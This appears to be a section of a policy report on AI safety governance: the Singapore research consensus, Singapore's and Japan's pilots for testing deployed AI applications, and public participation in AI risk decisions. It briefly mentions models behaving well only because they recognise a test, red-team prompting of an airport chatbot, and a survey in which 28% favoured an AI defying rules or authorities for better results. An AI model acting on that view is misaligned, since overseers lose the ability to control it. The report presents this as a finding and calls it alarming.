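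This approach avoids some of the disputes that the report has to describe. Researchers who disagree completely about how likely people are to lose control of AI can still agree that testers need to know when a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. Rival companies may also find it easier to agree. Casper and Mindermann (2026) argue in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that competitors often give up little by sharing safety research, at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

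The second meeting, in May 2026, brought in people whom Bengio's report had not reached. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Employees of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office also took part, but the list of contributors includes no American officials. Everyone contributed as an individual, so their participation does not commit their employers to anything.

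The 2025 text grouped research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, helping society withstand misuse and failures, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also produced a companion report on managing AI agents. Its ten principles include giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

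Experts can agree on a long list of priorities more easily than a short one. The 2026 priorities range from screening orders for synthetic DNA to trials of how chatbots affect mental health, so they offer limited help to a funder who can pay for only one project. Agreement on what to research also can't settle whether a danger is serious enough to justify delaying a model. To decide that, a government needs the kind of evidence that Bengio's report collects and its own judgement about acceptable risk.

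The Singapore text is also not an independent check on the report, because many of the same people worked on both. Bengio sits on the Singapore text's steering committee, and Casper and Mindermann, two of its lead writers in 2026, worked on the report's first full edition.

Lack of research is no longer the main obstacle to preventing some harms. Casper and Mindermann describe the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature, and say the difficulty is agreeing on standards and getting companies to adopt them. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

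## Companies that use AI: pilots in Singapore and Japan

Institutes and expert panels mostly study AI models in isolation, but most people use a model as part of another product, such as a hospital's software or an airport's chatbot. The companies that build these products choose the model's instructions, the documents it can search and the people who see its answers. Any of these choices can cause a failure that a test of the model alone would miss.

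The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit in Singapore, gives two reasons for testing the finished product. One is context. A customer service chatbot in Malaysia has to avoid offending local religious and racial sensitivities, and the foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) notes that the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers depends on a country's norms and legal precedents. The other is complexity, because a product has more parts that can fail than a model alone. For example, a chatbot's badly set filter can block a reasonable question before it reaches the model, which would have answered it well.

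Testing products can't replace testing the models they are built on. An airport has no reason to check whether the model behind its chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, and it would be wasteful for a thousand companies using the same model to each discover the same flaw.

### Who ran the Singapore pilot

The foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot with its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates the sector. Singapore's AI safety institute was involved only indirectly, through IMDA. According to the institute's *About Us*, IMDA sets its basic policy and represents it abroad, while the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the technical work. The centre is not named as an organiser or participant in the pilot. The government launched the pilot at the Paris summit, and MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI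 Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) lists it separately from the institute's joint tests with other countries.

Between February and May 2025, the organisers brought together 17 deployers and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore. The deployers included the banks Standard Chartered and UOB, the drug company MSD and the national health technology agency, Synapxe. Twelve of the 17 applications were for staff and five for customers or the public. Sixteen were already in use, though seven of those were in beta or open to a limited group.

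Each deployer had to have an outside firm test its application as well as the model. Deployers chose the risks they cared about most. Inaccurate answers ranked first, followed by breaches of industry rules and harmful content. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, and many pairs of deployers and testers needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

### A hospital and an airport

Changi General Hospital had built a tool on a fine-tuned version of Claude. It reads a patient's colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, and recommends follow-up in line with American guidelines. The hospital already scored the summaries automatically, but wanted to know whether it could trust the scores enough to stop checking every summary by hand.

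AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting firm, tested the tool on about 100 anonymised reports for which medical experts had supplied the correct answers. SoftServe compared the eight facts the tool extracted from each report, and the recommendation it made, with the experts' answers. It also wrote a simple program that applied the guidelines to the extracted facts, to check whether the tool's recommendation followed from them.

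The overall results are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe shared two findings. Extracting the facts one at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once, as the hospital's tool did. The tool also sometimes reached the right recommendation from a wrong fact, because another fact in the report led to the same advice. Checking only the final advice would have missed these errors, though the same errors could lead to wrong advice for other patients. Anthropic could hardly have found either problem by testing Claude, since both depended on how the hospital used it.

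Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about topics such as check-in and transport. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes tests of the chatbot by PRISM Eval, from Paris, and Guardrails AI, from San Francisco. PRISM Eval sent it about 27,000 prompts designed to draw out hateful, illegal or otherwise harmful answers. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 ordinary and unusual conversations on each topic, looking for invented facts, toxic language and refusals to answer questions that the chatbot had the information to answer.

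The published findings are mostly about the testing. The simulated conversations revealed recurring patterns, and the testers shifted their focus halfway through to the problems that affected users most. PRISM Eval's tool had been designed largely for models on their own and needed more techniques suited to a chatbot with its own filters. PRISM Eval could report how many steps it took, on average, to get a bad answer, but there is no industry standard for how many steps are enough, so the airport had to judge the result by its own expectations.

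The firm that tested Synapxe's health chatbot had the same difficulty. AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) warns that a safety score of 4.9 out of 5 could still hide critical risks if nobody has decided what counts as safe enough.

### From the pilot to a testing guide

Thirteen of the 17 deployers had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Public benchmarks were little help with questions about a company's own documents, so most teams wrote new tests or simulated users. Most also used a second model to grade the answers, and found that people had to check its grading carefully. The foundation concluded that companies need human experts at every stage and tend to underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes.

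These lessons contributed to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide published in January 2026 after more than 60 companies commented on a draft. The draft covered the risks of invented or inaccurate answers, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts, and the final version added bias in decisions. It advises companies to test the whole application first, then its parts if the results are poor. It sets no universal pass mark, because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service.

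In April 2026 Singapore also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI systems (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). If the standards bodies adopt it, it will have more authority than the voluntary guide.

The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Deployers and testers choose each other, complete the tests within three months and publish a case study. By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. The newer applications include a hiring agent, a legal research tool and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

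Some pilot participants had asked for a way to accredit testing firms, and the government announced one in May 2026. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says that accreditation will be free, last 12 months and cover a firm's competence, but will not guarantee that the systems it tests are safe. The foundation expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. All six firms it named as interested had been testers in the pilot, so they know the work, but they also stand to gain customers from a scheme they helped to shape.

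### Japan's standing groups

Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and a council of ministries and a steering committee connect it to the rest of government (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). Its head, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurer SOMPO Holdings, according to MEXT (2026), Japan's education and science ministry. She understands the problems of companies that use AI, but the institute's guidance may affect her other employer.

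The institute began with general guides. In September 2024 it adopted a guide to evaluating AI safety, written for organisations that develop or provide AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AISI guide on evaluation perspectives in Artificial Intelligence safety*. The guide lists ten things to examine, including privacy, fairness, security and whether outsiders can verify how a system works. A companion guide explains red-teaming. The institute has since released an open-source tool for running evaluations.

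A company still has to work out what "fairness" or "robustness" means for its own product. In March 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute set up a working group, led mainly by private firms, to help with this. The institute's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes four subgroups: healthcare, robotics, data quality, and conformity assessment (checking whether a system meets set requirements). Members pick a use of AI, identify what could go wrong, write test scenarios, run them and turn the results into guidance.

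The health technology company Ubie leads the healthcare subgroup. Other members include the medical companies CMIC and MICIN and the food company Ajinomoto, according to the Japan Digital Health Alliance (2026), an industry group that works closely with the subgroup. Ubie's director of government affairs, a former communications ministry official, also leads the alliance's corresponding group, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Healthcare Sector* (2026). On 3 April 2026 the subgroup published the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026), which adapts the institute's general list to healthcare and sets out what to check at each phase of a product's life.

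Yoshihiro Nakabo of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research institute, leads the robotics subgroup. *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み* (Nakabo, 2026) lists Hitachi, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Panasonic and Fujitsu among the members. The subgroup meets jointly with a robotics industry body. Besides collisions, the subgroup considers the risk that a talking robot could intimidate people or mislead them into danger.

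A scenario from Japan's Cabinet Office shows why the setting matters. A care robot asked to take someone in a wheelchair to another part of the building must avoid the escalator, even if it is the shortest route. When the same robot is guiding a child who can walk, it may use the escalator but should hold the child's hand. A tester therefore cannot judge whether the robot is safe just from knowing that it can recognise an escalator.

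According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *ロボティクスSWGの取組状況と今後の進め方について* (2025), the robotics subgroup aimed to produce a guideline for companies that make or supply AI robots, on a schedule that ran to March 2026. In April 2026, the conformity subgroup published a report on how to assess people and AI systems working together. For the current financial year, the institute has invited ministries to propose subgroups for other fields and suggested more work on AI agents and robots.

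### Named pairs or standing groups

| | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | AI Verify Foundation and IMDA | AI safety institute |
| Form | Short projects, each pairing a deployer with outside testers | Standing groups of companies and researchers |
| Who chooses the risks | Each deployer, for its own application | The group, for its field |
| Main products | Case studies, a testing guide, accreditation of testers | General guides, a healthcare guide, a testing tool |

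Singapore's approach produces more concrete evidence. Readers can see how many reports the hospital used and which method worked better, and a company with a similar tool can copy the test. But the participants volunteered, and most of their applications already had a person checking the output, so these applications may be safer than average.

Japan's groups can return to the same subject for years and write for a whole field, including companies that would never volunteer for a test. Their weakness is that Ubie and other suppliers help write the criteria that customers may use to judge those suppliers' products. Outsiders with no stake in the sector would be more independent but would know less about how clinics use such products.

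Singapore's testers have commercial interests too. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says that a testing firm may use the scheme to win business, particularly if it has already done a test for free. A firm hoping for a contract has some reason to test leniently. The deployer can also choose which risks to test, who tests them and what counts as a pass, and can keep the results private. These terms make it easier to recruit companies to the scheme, but customers learn little from knowing that a product has been through it.

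### What changed at deployers and developers

The best evidence that the pilot affected deployers is that some came back, since organisations rarely commit staff again to something they found useless. Changi General Hospital returned in 2026 with a different tester and a different application, a chatbot that helps junior doctors find clinical guidance. The technology company NCS and the chatbot maker Fourtitude also returned. NCS's *Assuring trustworthy AI* describes a framework, developed with its tester, for ranking errors by the harm they could do. For example, inventing details of a government programme is a more urgent problem than being too informal.

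There is less evidence that the products became safer. PRISM Eval's plan for its work with the airport was a first test, improvements, and a second test to check them, but the published case study gives no scores from before and after. The hospital's findings pointed to a better way of extracting facts, but the case study does not record whether the hospital adopted it. The hospital had been evaluating its tool before the pilot, so it might have found the problem anyway. The organisers did not ask for test results, so even IMDA may not know how many products improved.

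In Japan, the business and medical press have covered the healthcare guide, so people in the field may have heard of it, but the coverage doesn't show that any hospital or supplier changed a product because of it. The companies that wrote the guide are the most likely to use it, and they may already have been doing much of what it recommends.

Little seems to have reached the developers of the underlying models. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *First of its Kind Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox for Trusted AI* (2023), an earlier Singaporean scheme was supposed to bring together a model developer, a deployer and an outside tester for each test where possible, so that developers could learn what testers needed from them. The 2025 pilot paired only deployers and testers. In its guide, IMDA thanks Meta and Mistral for their support but does not say what they contributed or whether they changed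 a model.

Japan's closest recorded contact with the leading developers was a forum in Hiroshima in January 2026. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *事業実証WGの成果について* (2026) reports that the working group presented its projects there, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft spoke about their safety work. The developers may have learned something useful, but a conference talk is an unreliable way to get a fault fixed.

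Deployers can fix many faults themselves by rewriting instructions or adjusting a filter. They need the developer when the fault is in the model, and a small company may have little influence over a supplier as large as OpenAI. Singapore's organisers could help by collecting faults that several deployers find in the same model and reporting them jointly to its developer. The organisers would have to ask participants for at least some of the results that the current rules let participants keep private.

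## Civil society and the public

The companies in the Singaporean and Japanese projects volunteered and chose which risks to test for. People who use their products, or are affected by them, rarely get either choice. A public body can involve these people by studying them, as a pollster would, or by asking for their views without committing to act on them. It can also promise beforehand that somebody with power will act on their views or at least explain why not. AI safety institutes have often studied the public and sometimes asked for its views, but there is little sign that any of them has made such a promise.

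### People as research subjects

Much of UK AISI's contact with the public is through research. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute surveyed a sample of 2,028 people matched to the British census and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and about 4% did so every day. It also monitored a Reddit community of more than two million users devoted to AI companions. During one service outage, people posted at over 30 times the usual rate, and many described anxiety, depression or lost sleep.

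In another survey of nearly 2,500 voters, 32% of those who used chatbots had consulted one about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount.

Research like this can reveal harms that no company has reported. But others choose the questions, and participants have no say in what happens next. The survey can show how many people turn to a chatbot for comfort, but it can show whether they want its developer to change it only if a researcher asks.

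The public also had limited access to the AI Security Institute's findings about AI models. Until December 2025, the institute shared them mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The AI Security Institute's founding paper suggested building platforms for collective input into how companies train models. Judging by their titles, none of the posts the institute had listed by late October 2026 reports a public deliberation. The closest are studies of users, such as one on whether people want AI to seem more human.

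### Who had a voice at Bletchley

The British government asked for views before the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a programme of 24 events, most of them attended by a minister. The partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the industry body techUK and the entrepreneurs' network Founders Forum. No trade union or consumer group was a partner.

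People at the events raised disinformation, fraud, job losses and bias, as well as the frontier risks on the summit's agenda. Some wanted citizens to help gather evidence on how AI affects society. Others worried that complicated rules would favour large technology companies over small ones. The government warned that its summary represented neither official policy nor a consensus. It also warned that the summary could include views expressed by only one participant, so readers cannot tell how many people held each view.

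Among other things, participants asked for a shared assessment of the worldwide evidence, and at the summit governments agreed to support one, which became the International AI Safety Report. But the British government was probably planning the report already, since it published its summary the day before the summit and remarked that Britain would be well placed to lead such an assessment.

The government also promised that its new institute would explore the social harms people had raised, including bias and disinformation. The institute has kept studying political persuasion and emotional dependence. However, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian describes the renaming as a move towards security and crime. The consultation did not require ministers to ask the earlier participants about this change.

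Many groups felt shut out even in 2023. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose member unions represent 5.5 million British workers. They objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules, while people who had lost a job or a loan because of an algorithm were left out. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table".

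Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that, according to Sunak's representative, Matt Clifford, only 100 people could attend because the venue was small. The venue's size doesn't explain how those guests were chosen. A few civil society groups were included, but ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called the list "far from inclusive".

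### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data, a campaign group that had helped to organise the letter, also set up the People's Panel on AI as an alternative, bringing together 11 members of the public during the summit. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*, the Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, selected them at random to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups, regions and levels of deprivation. The selection also took into account how familiar they were with AI.

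Over four days the members tried AI tools, questioned experts and attended the AI Fringe, a set of public events held around the summit. They watched the summit itself on a livestream. Each day they discussed what they had learned, and at the end they recommended how AI should develop and how the public might take part in decisions about it.

The panel's members watched the summit on a screen, so they could hardly have changed it, and any influence would have to come afterwards. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), published two weeks after the summit, Connected by Data mentioned an article about AI and climate change that referred to the panel, and asked readers where else people were using its work. Connected by Data's *People's Panel Bulletin* (2024), from February, reports a two-page brief for a techUK conference, which combined the panel's recommendations with a case for continuing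 public engagement. Members had also joined discussions about AI in schools, and one had spoken at a regional education conference.

According to UKAIRS, a British symposium on AI research, the panel later worked with Public Voices in AI, a research programme that also surveyed more than 3,500 people about their attitudes to the technology. This is a respectable result for four days' work by 11 people, but the organisers' accounts of what followed cover conferences and research rather than decisions by ministers or developers. The government had not convened the panel, so it had made no promise to follow the recommendations.

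### The American listening session of 2024

On 13 September 2024 the US institute's leaders and staff met academics and civil society groups at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, to get advice before the international network of institutes first met that November. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) lists 15 participating organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND, the National Fair Housing Alliance and a Senegalese university. At least three of the 15 already belonged to the US institute's consortium.

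The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This lets a researcher criticise an agency without risking a future grant. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the institute listened more to RAND than to a housing charity.

The participants wanted the institute to clarify its mission and to examine present harms as well as future security threats. They suggested that it create templates for reporting harms and put the reports in a database for independent analysis. They also suggested that governments consider paying civil society groups to contribute. They wanted the institute to listen to smaller companies and open-source developers, not just the makers of large proprietary models.

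| Request in September 2024 | Later record |
|---|---|
| Explain the network's aims | A mission statement in November 2024 set out four tasks |
| Take account of more languages and of countries with fewer resources | Joint tests covered up to ten languages, and Kenya took part in the network |
| Work on the origins and misuse of AI-generated content | Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on its risks in November 2024 |
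| Test effects in use, with help from social scientists | The network's first guidance covers only automated tests of models |
| Show outsiders how developers respond to test results | Companies have described a few fixes, but the US institute had stopped publishing model assessments by August 2026 |

The session probably had little effect on the money or the languages, even though the first three rows look encouraging. NIST already had orders to work on AI-made content, and funders rarely commit that much within two months of a first conversation. The first joint test, which included several languages, was already finished by November. The mission statement is a more plausible effect, though a new network would have needed one anyway.

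The requests in the last two rows would have changed the institute's work the most, and they made the least progress. Neglect may be only part of the reason. The administration changed four months after the session, NIST's priorities changed with it, and nonbinding advice is unlikely to survive a change of government.

### Testing a model or testing its effects

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, had been making a similar case to the British institute. Its researchers interviewed dozens of specialists in AI evaluation and in safety rules for fields such as medicine. Its *Safety first?* (May 2024) concludes that tests of a model cannot establish whether the products built on it are safe.

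Some of its reasons concern the tests themselves. A developer can train a model on the questions or choose tests the model does well on. Small changes after a test can undo a safeguard, so an institute may approve of one version while the public uses another. The deeper objection is that safety depends on where people use a system and how it changes their behaviour. Regulators can judge an aircraft engine fairly well in advance because they know what it will be used for, but they know much less about the future uses of a general-purpose model. An institute might correctly find that a model gives no useful help with a biological weapon without learning whether a hiring tool built on the same model rejects people unfairly.

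The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that UK AISI work with the regulators of particular industries to test products in context, starting with AI tools that the government was trying out. It also wanted new laws to let UK AISI and the regulators obtain models and training data and block dangerous releases. It warned that effective regulation on this scale could cost more than £100 million a year, and that the industry might have to pay part of that through fees.

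UK AISI's later work addresses some of this criticism. In 2024 it usually tested models by sending them questions through a company's ordinary interface. It has since tested companies' safeguards and internal monitors and studied AI's effects on voters and lonely people. In 2025 it awarded 20 grants for research on AI's wider risks to society. However, its studies of how people use AI still describe broad patterns, and a patient or job applicant can seldom learn from them whether a particular product is safe.

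UK AISI cannot reasonably test every product in Britain, and the government has a fair argument that existing regulators should oversee AI at the point of use. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants those regulators involved, but it and the government disagree over whether regulators can manage without UK AISI's technical help and stronger powers. In ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute's Andrew Strait accepts that evaluations give useful insights but says they lack robust standards. He wants regulators to use evaluations but not rely on them alone.

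### When the organiser has to respond

In some public exercises outside the institutes, a decision-maker had agreed beforehand to use the results. Two of the best known date from 2023 and 2024, which makes them old given how quickly AI changes.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic normally trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and its own staff had written the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. About 1,000 Americans, who matched the country by age, gender, income and region, proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers then used the votes to select rules, rewrote them as principles, and trained and tested a model on the result (*C3AI*, 2025).

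*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the public's model performed as well as the original or better, but warns that the process let the majority rule. A group that AI treats badly may be too small to win such a vote. It was also unclear how far the votes affected the chatbot's behaviour because, according to *C3AI*, researchers had not yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow each principle.

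Taiwan's government held an assembly on false information online in March 2024. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, later explained that fraudsters were using AI-generated fakes in advertisements and that Taiwan did not want to respond with censorship. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, the ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. It put 447 people into 44 online groups, 12 of them for people who worked in digital industries.

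The groups spent an afternoon discussing how to use AI against false information, including whether large platforms should regulate themselves more strictly, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. Software moderated the discussions, and participants had to persuade the others in their group before an idea could go further. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that participants looked for a balance between self-regulation and government oversight.

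Tang then met international technology companies to discuss the results and the commitments that citizens wanted from them, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The assembly could not compel the companies, but a minister presented its conclusions to people who could act on them. The assembly's main statistical weakness is that fewer than one in a hundred people answered the text message. Organisers can balance such a group by age and region, but its members may still care more about the subject than most people do.

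In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a set of difficult prompts, then compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports agreement of about 80%, with most disagreements over political, sexual and conspiracy-related content. The company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

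The 80% figure needs some caution because a model judged what the Model Spec required, and the model's earlier training on human preferences may have biased it towards the participants' answers. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether its proposed changes reflected what they meant. It did publish the data and its reasons for not making some changes, such as the risk that looser rules on political content could allow large-scale manipulation.

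| Exercise | Participants | Organiser | What happened to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 people in Britain | Connected by Data | Used at conferences and in research |
| Public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic trained a model on them |
| Information assembly, 2024 | 447 people in Taiwan | Digital ministry and partners | The minister took them to technology companies |
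| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | The company adopted some changes |

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, which in 2025 involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. The project's *Democracy and AI* says the British and American institutes used the findings to question their assumptions and shape their plans for testing. This is the nearest thing to evidence that a public deliberation influenced an institute, but the project names no test that either institute added or changed.

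Companies continue to experiment with public input. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes a forum on AI agents that Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal joined. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in public feedback. As of early December 2026, no institute is known to have held an equivalent exercise of its own.

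### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

One argument against involving the public is that most people lack the expertise and security clearance needed to test for dangerous abilities. Officials had such work in mind from the start. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which became UK AISI, announced seven initial members of its advisory board. Three came from national security, including the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Only one, the family doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, was there to speak for people who use AI in everyday services.

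This is a good reason to leave testing to specialists, but it doesn't settle what to do with the results. Suppose tests show that a model slightly improves a novice's chance of carrying out an attack and also speeds up vaccine research. Chemists can check both findings, but they have no special authority to decide whether the benefit is worth the danger, or who should bear that danger. *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023) asks "safety for whom, and from what?" At present, developers mostly answer that question, because they set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments.

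Members of the public seem able to take part in such decisions. In a 2023 exercise with OpenAI, participants wrote the five most popular statements, although the organisers supplied more statements than the participants did. More than 300 of the 1,000 participants volunteered for further discussions. These figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, and the project has an interest in showing that its methods work.

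The same account shows how much power an organiser keeps. The project rephrased or deleted statements that it could not act on, such as a participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". That makes sense when the question is how a chatbot should behave, but in a debate about acceptable risk it would remove one of the main positions before anyone could vote on it.

The public would not always be more cautious than the experts. In the Global Dialogues, 28% of participants thought an AI should go against existing rules or authorities when it works out that doing so would bring a better result. Many safety researchers would find that alarming. Anyone who wants the public to have a binding say has to either accept that it may choose more risk or explain which choices are off limits.

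Another objection, on democratic grounds, is that voters have already chosen a government and 11 or 447 other people have no right to overrule it. This would carry more weight if the British government decided which models companies may release, but it has no such power, so a public panel would mostly take influence away from developers.

Davies and Birtwistle suggest giving civil society groups a formal part in setting or scrutinising policy. Such groups have expertise and can follow a subject for years, while a citizens' panel may disband after four days. But a union or charity speaks for its own members or cause, so it can't replace a random sample of the public. An institute could use both. Its own staff would run the tests, campaign groups would question the methods, and a panel would consider an unclassified summary and advise on the level of risk. Ministers would have to promise to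 publish a reply, because otherwise they could easily ignore the panel's advice.

The panel would also need published information about the institutes' tests. UK AISI now publishes enough, but its American counterpart would first have to resume publishing its assessments.
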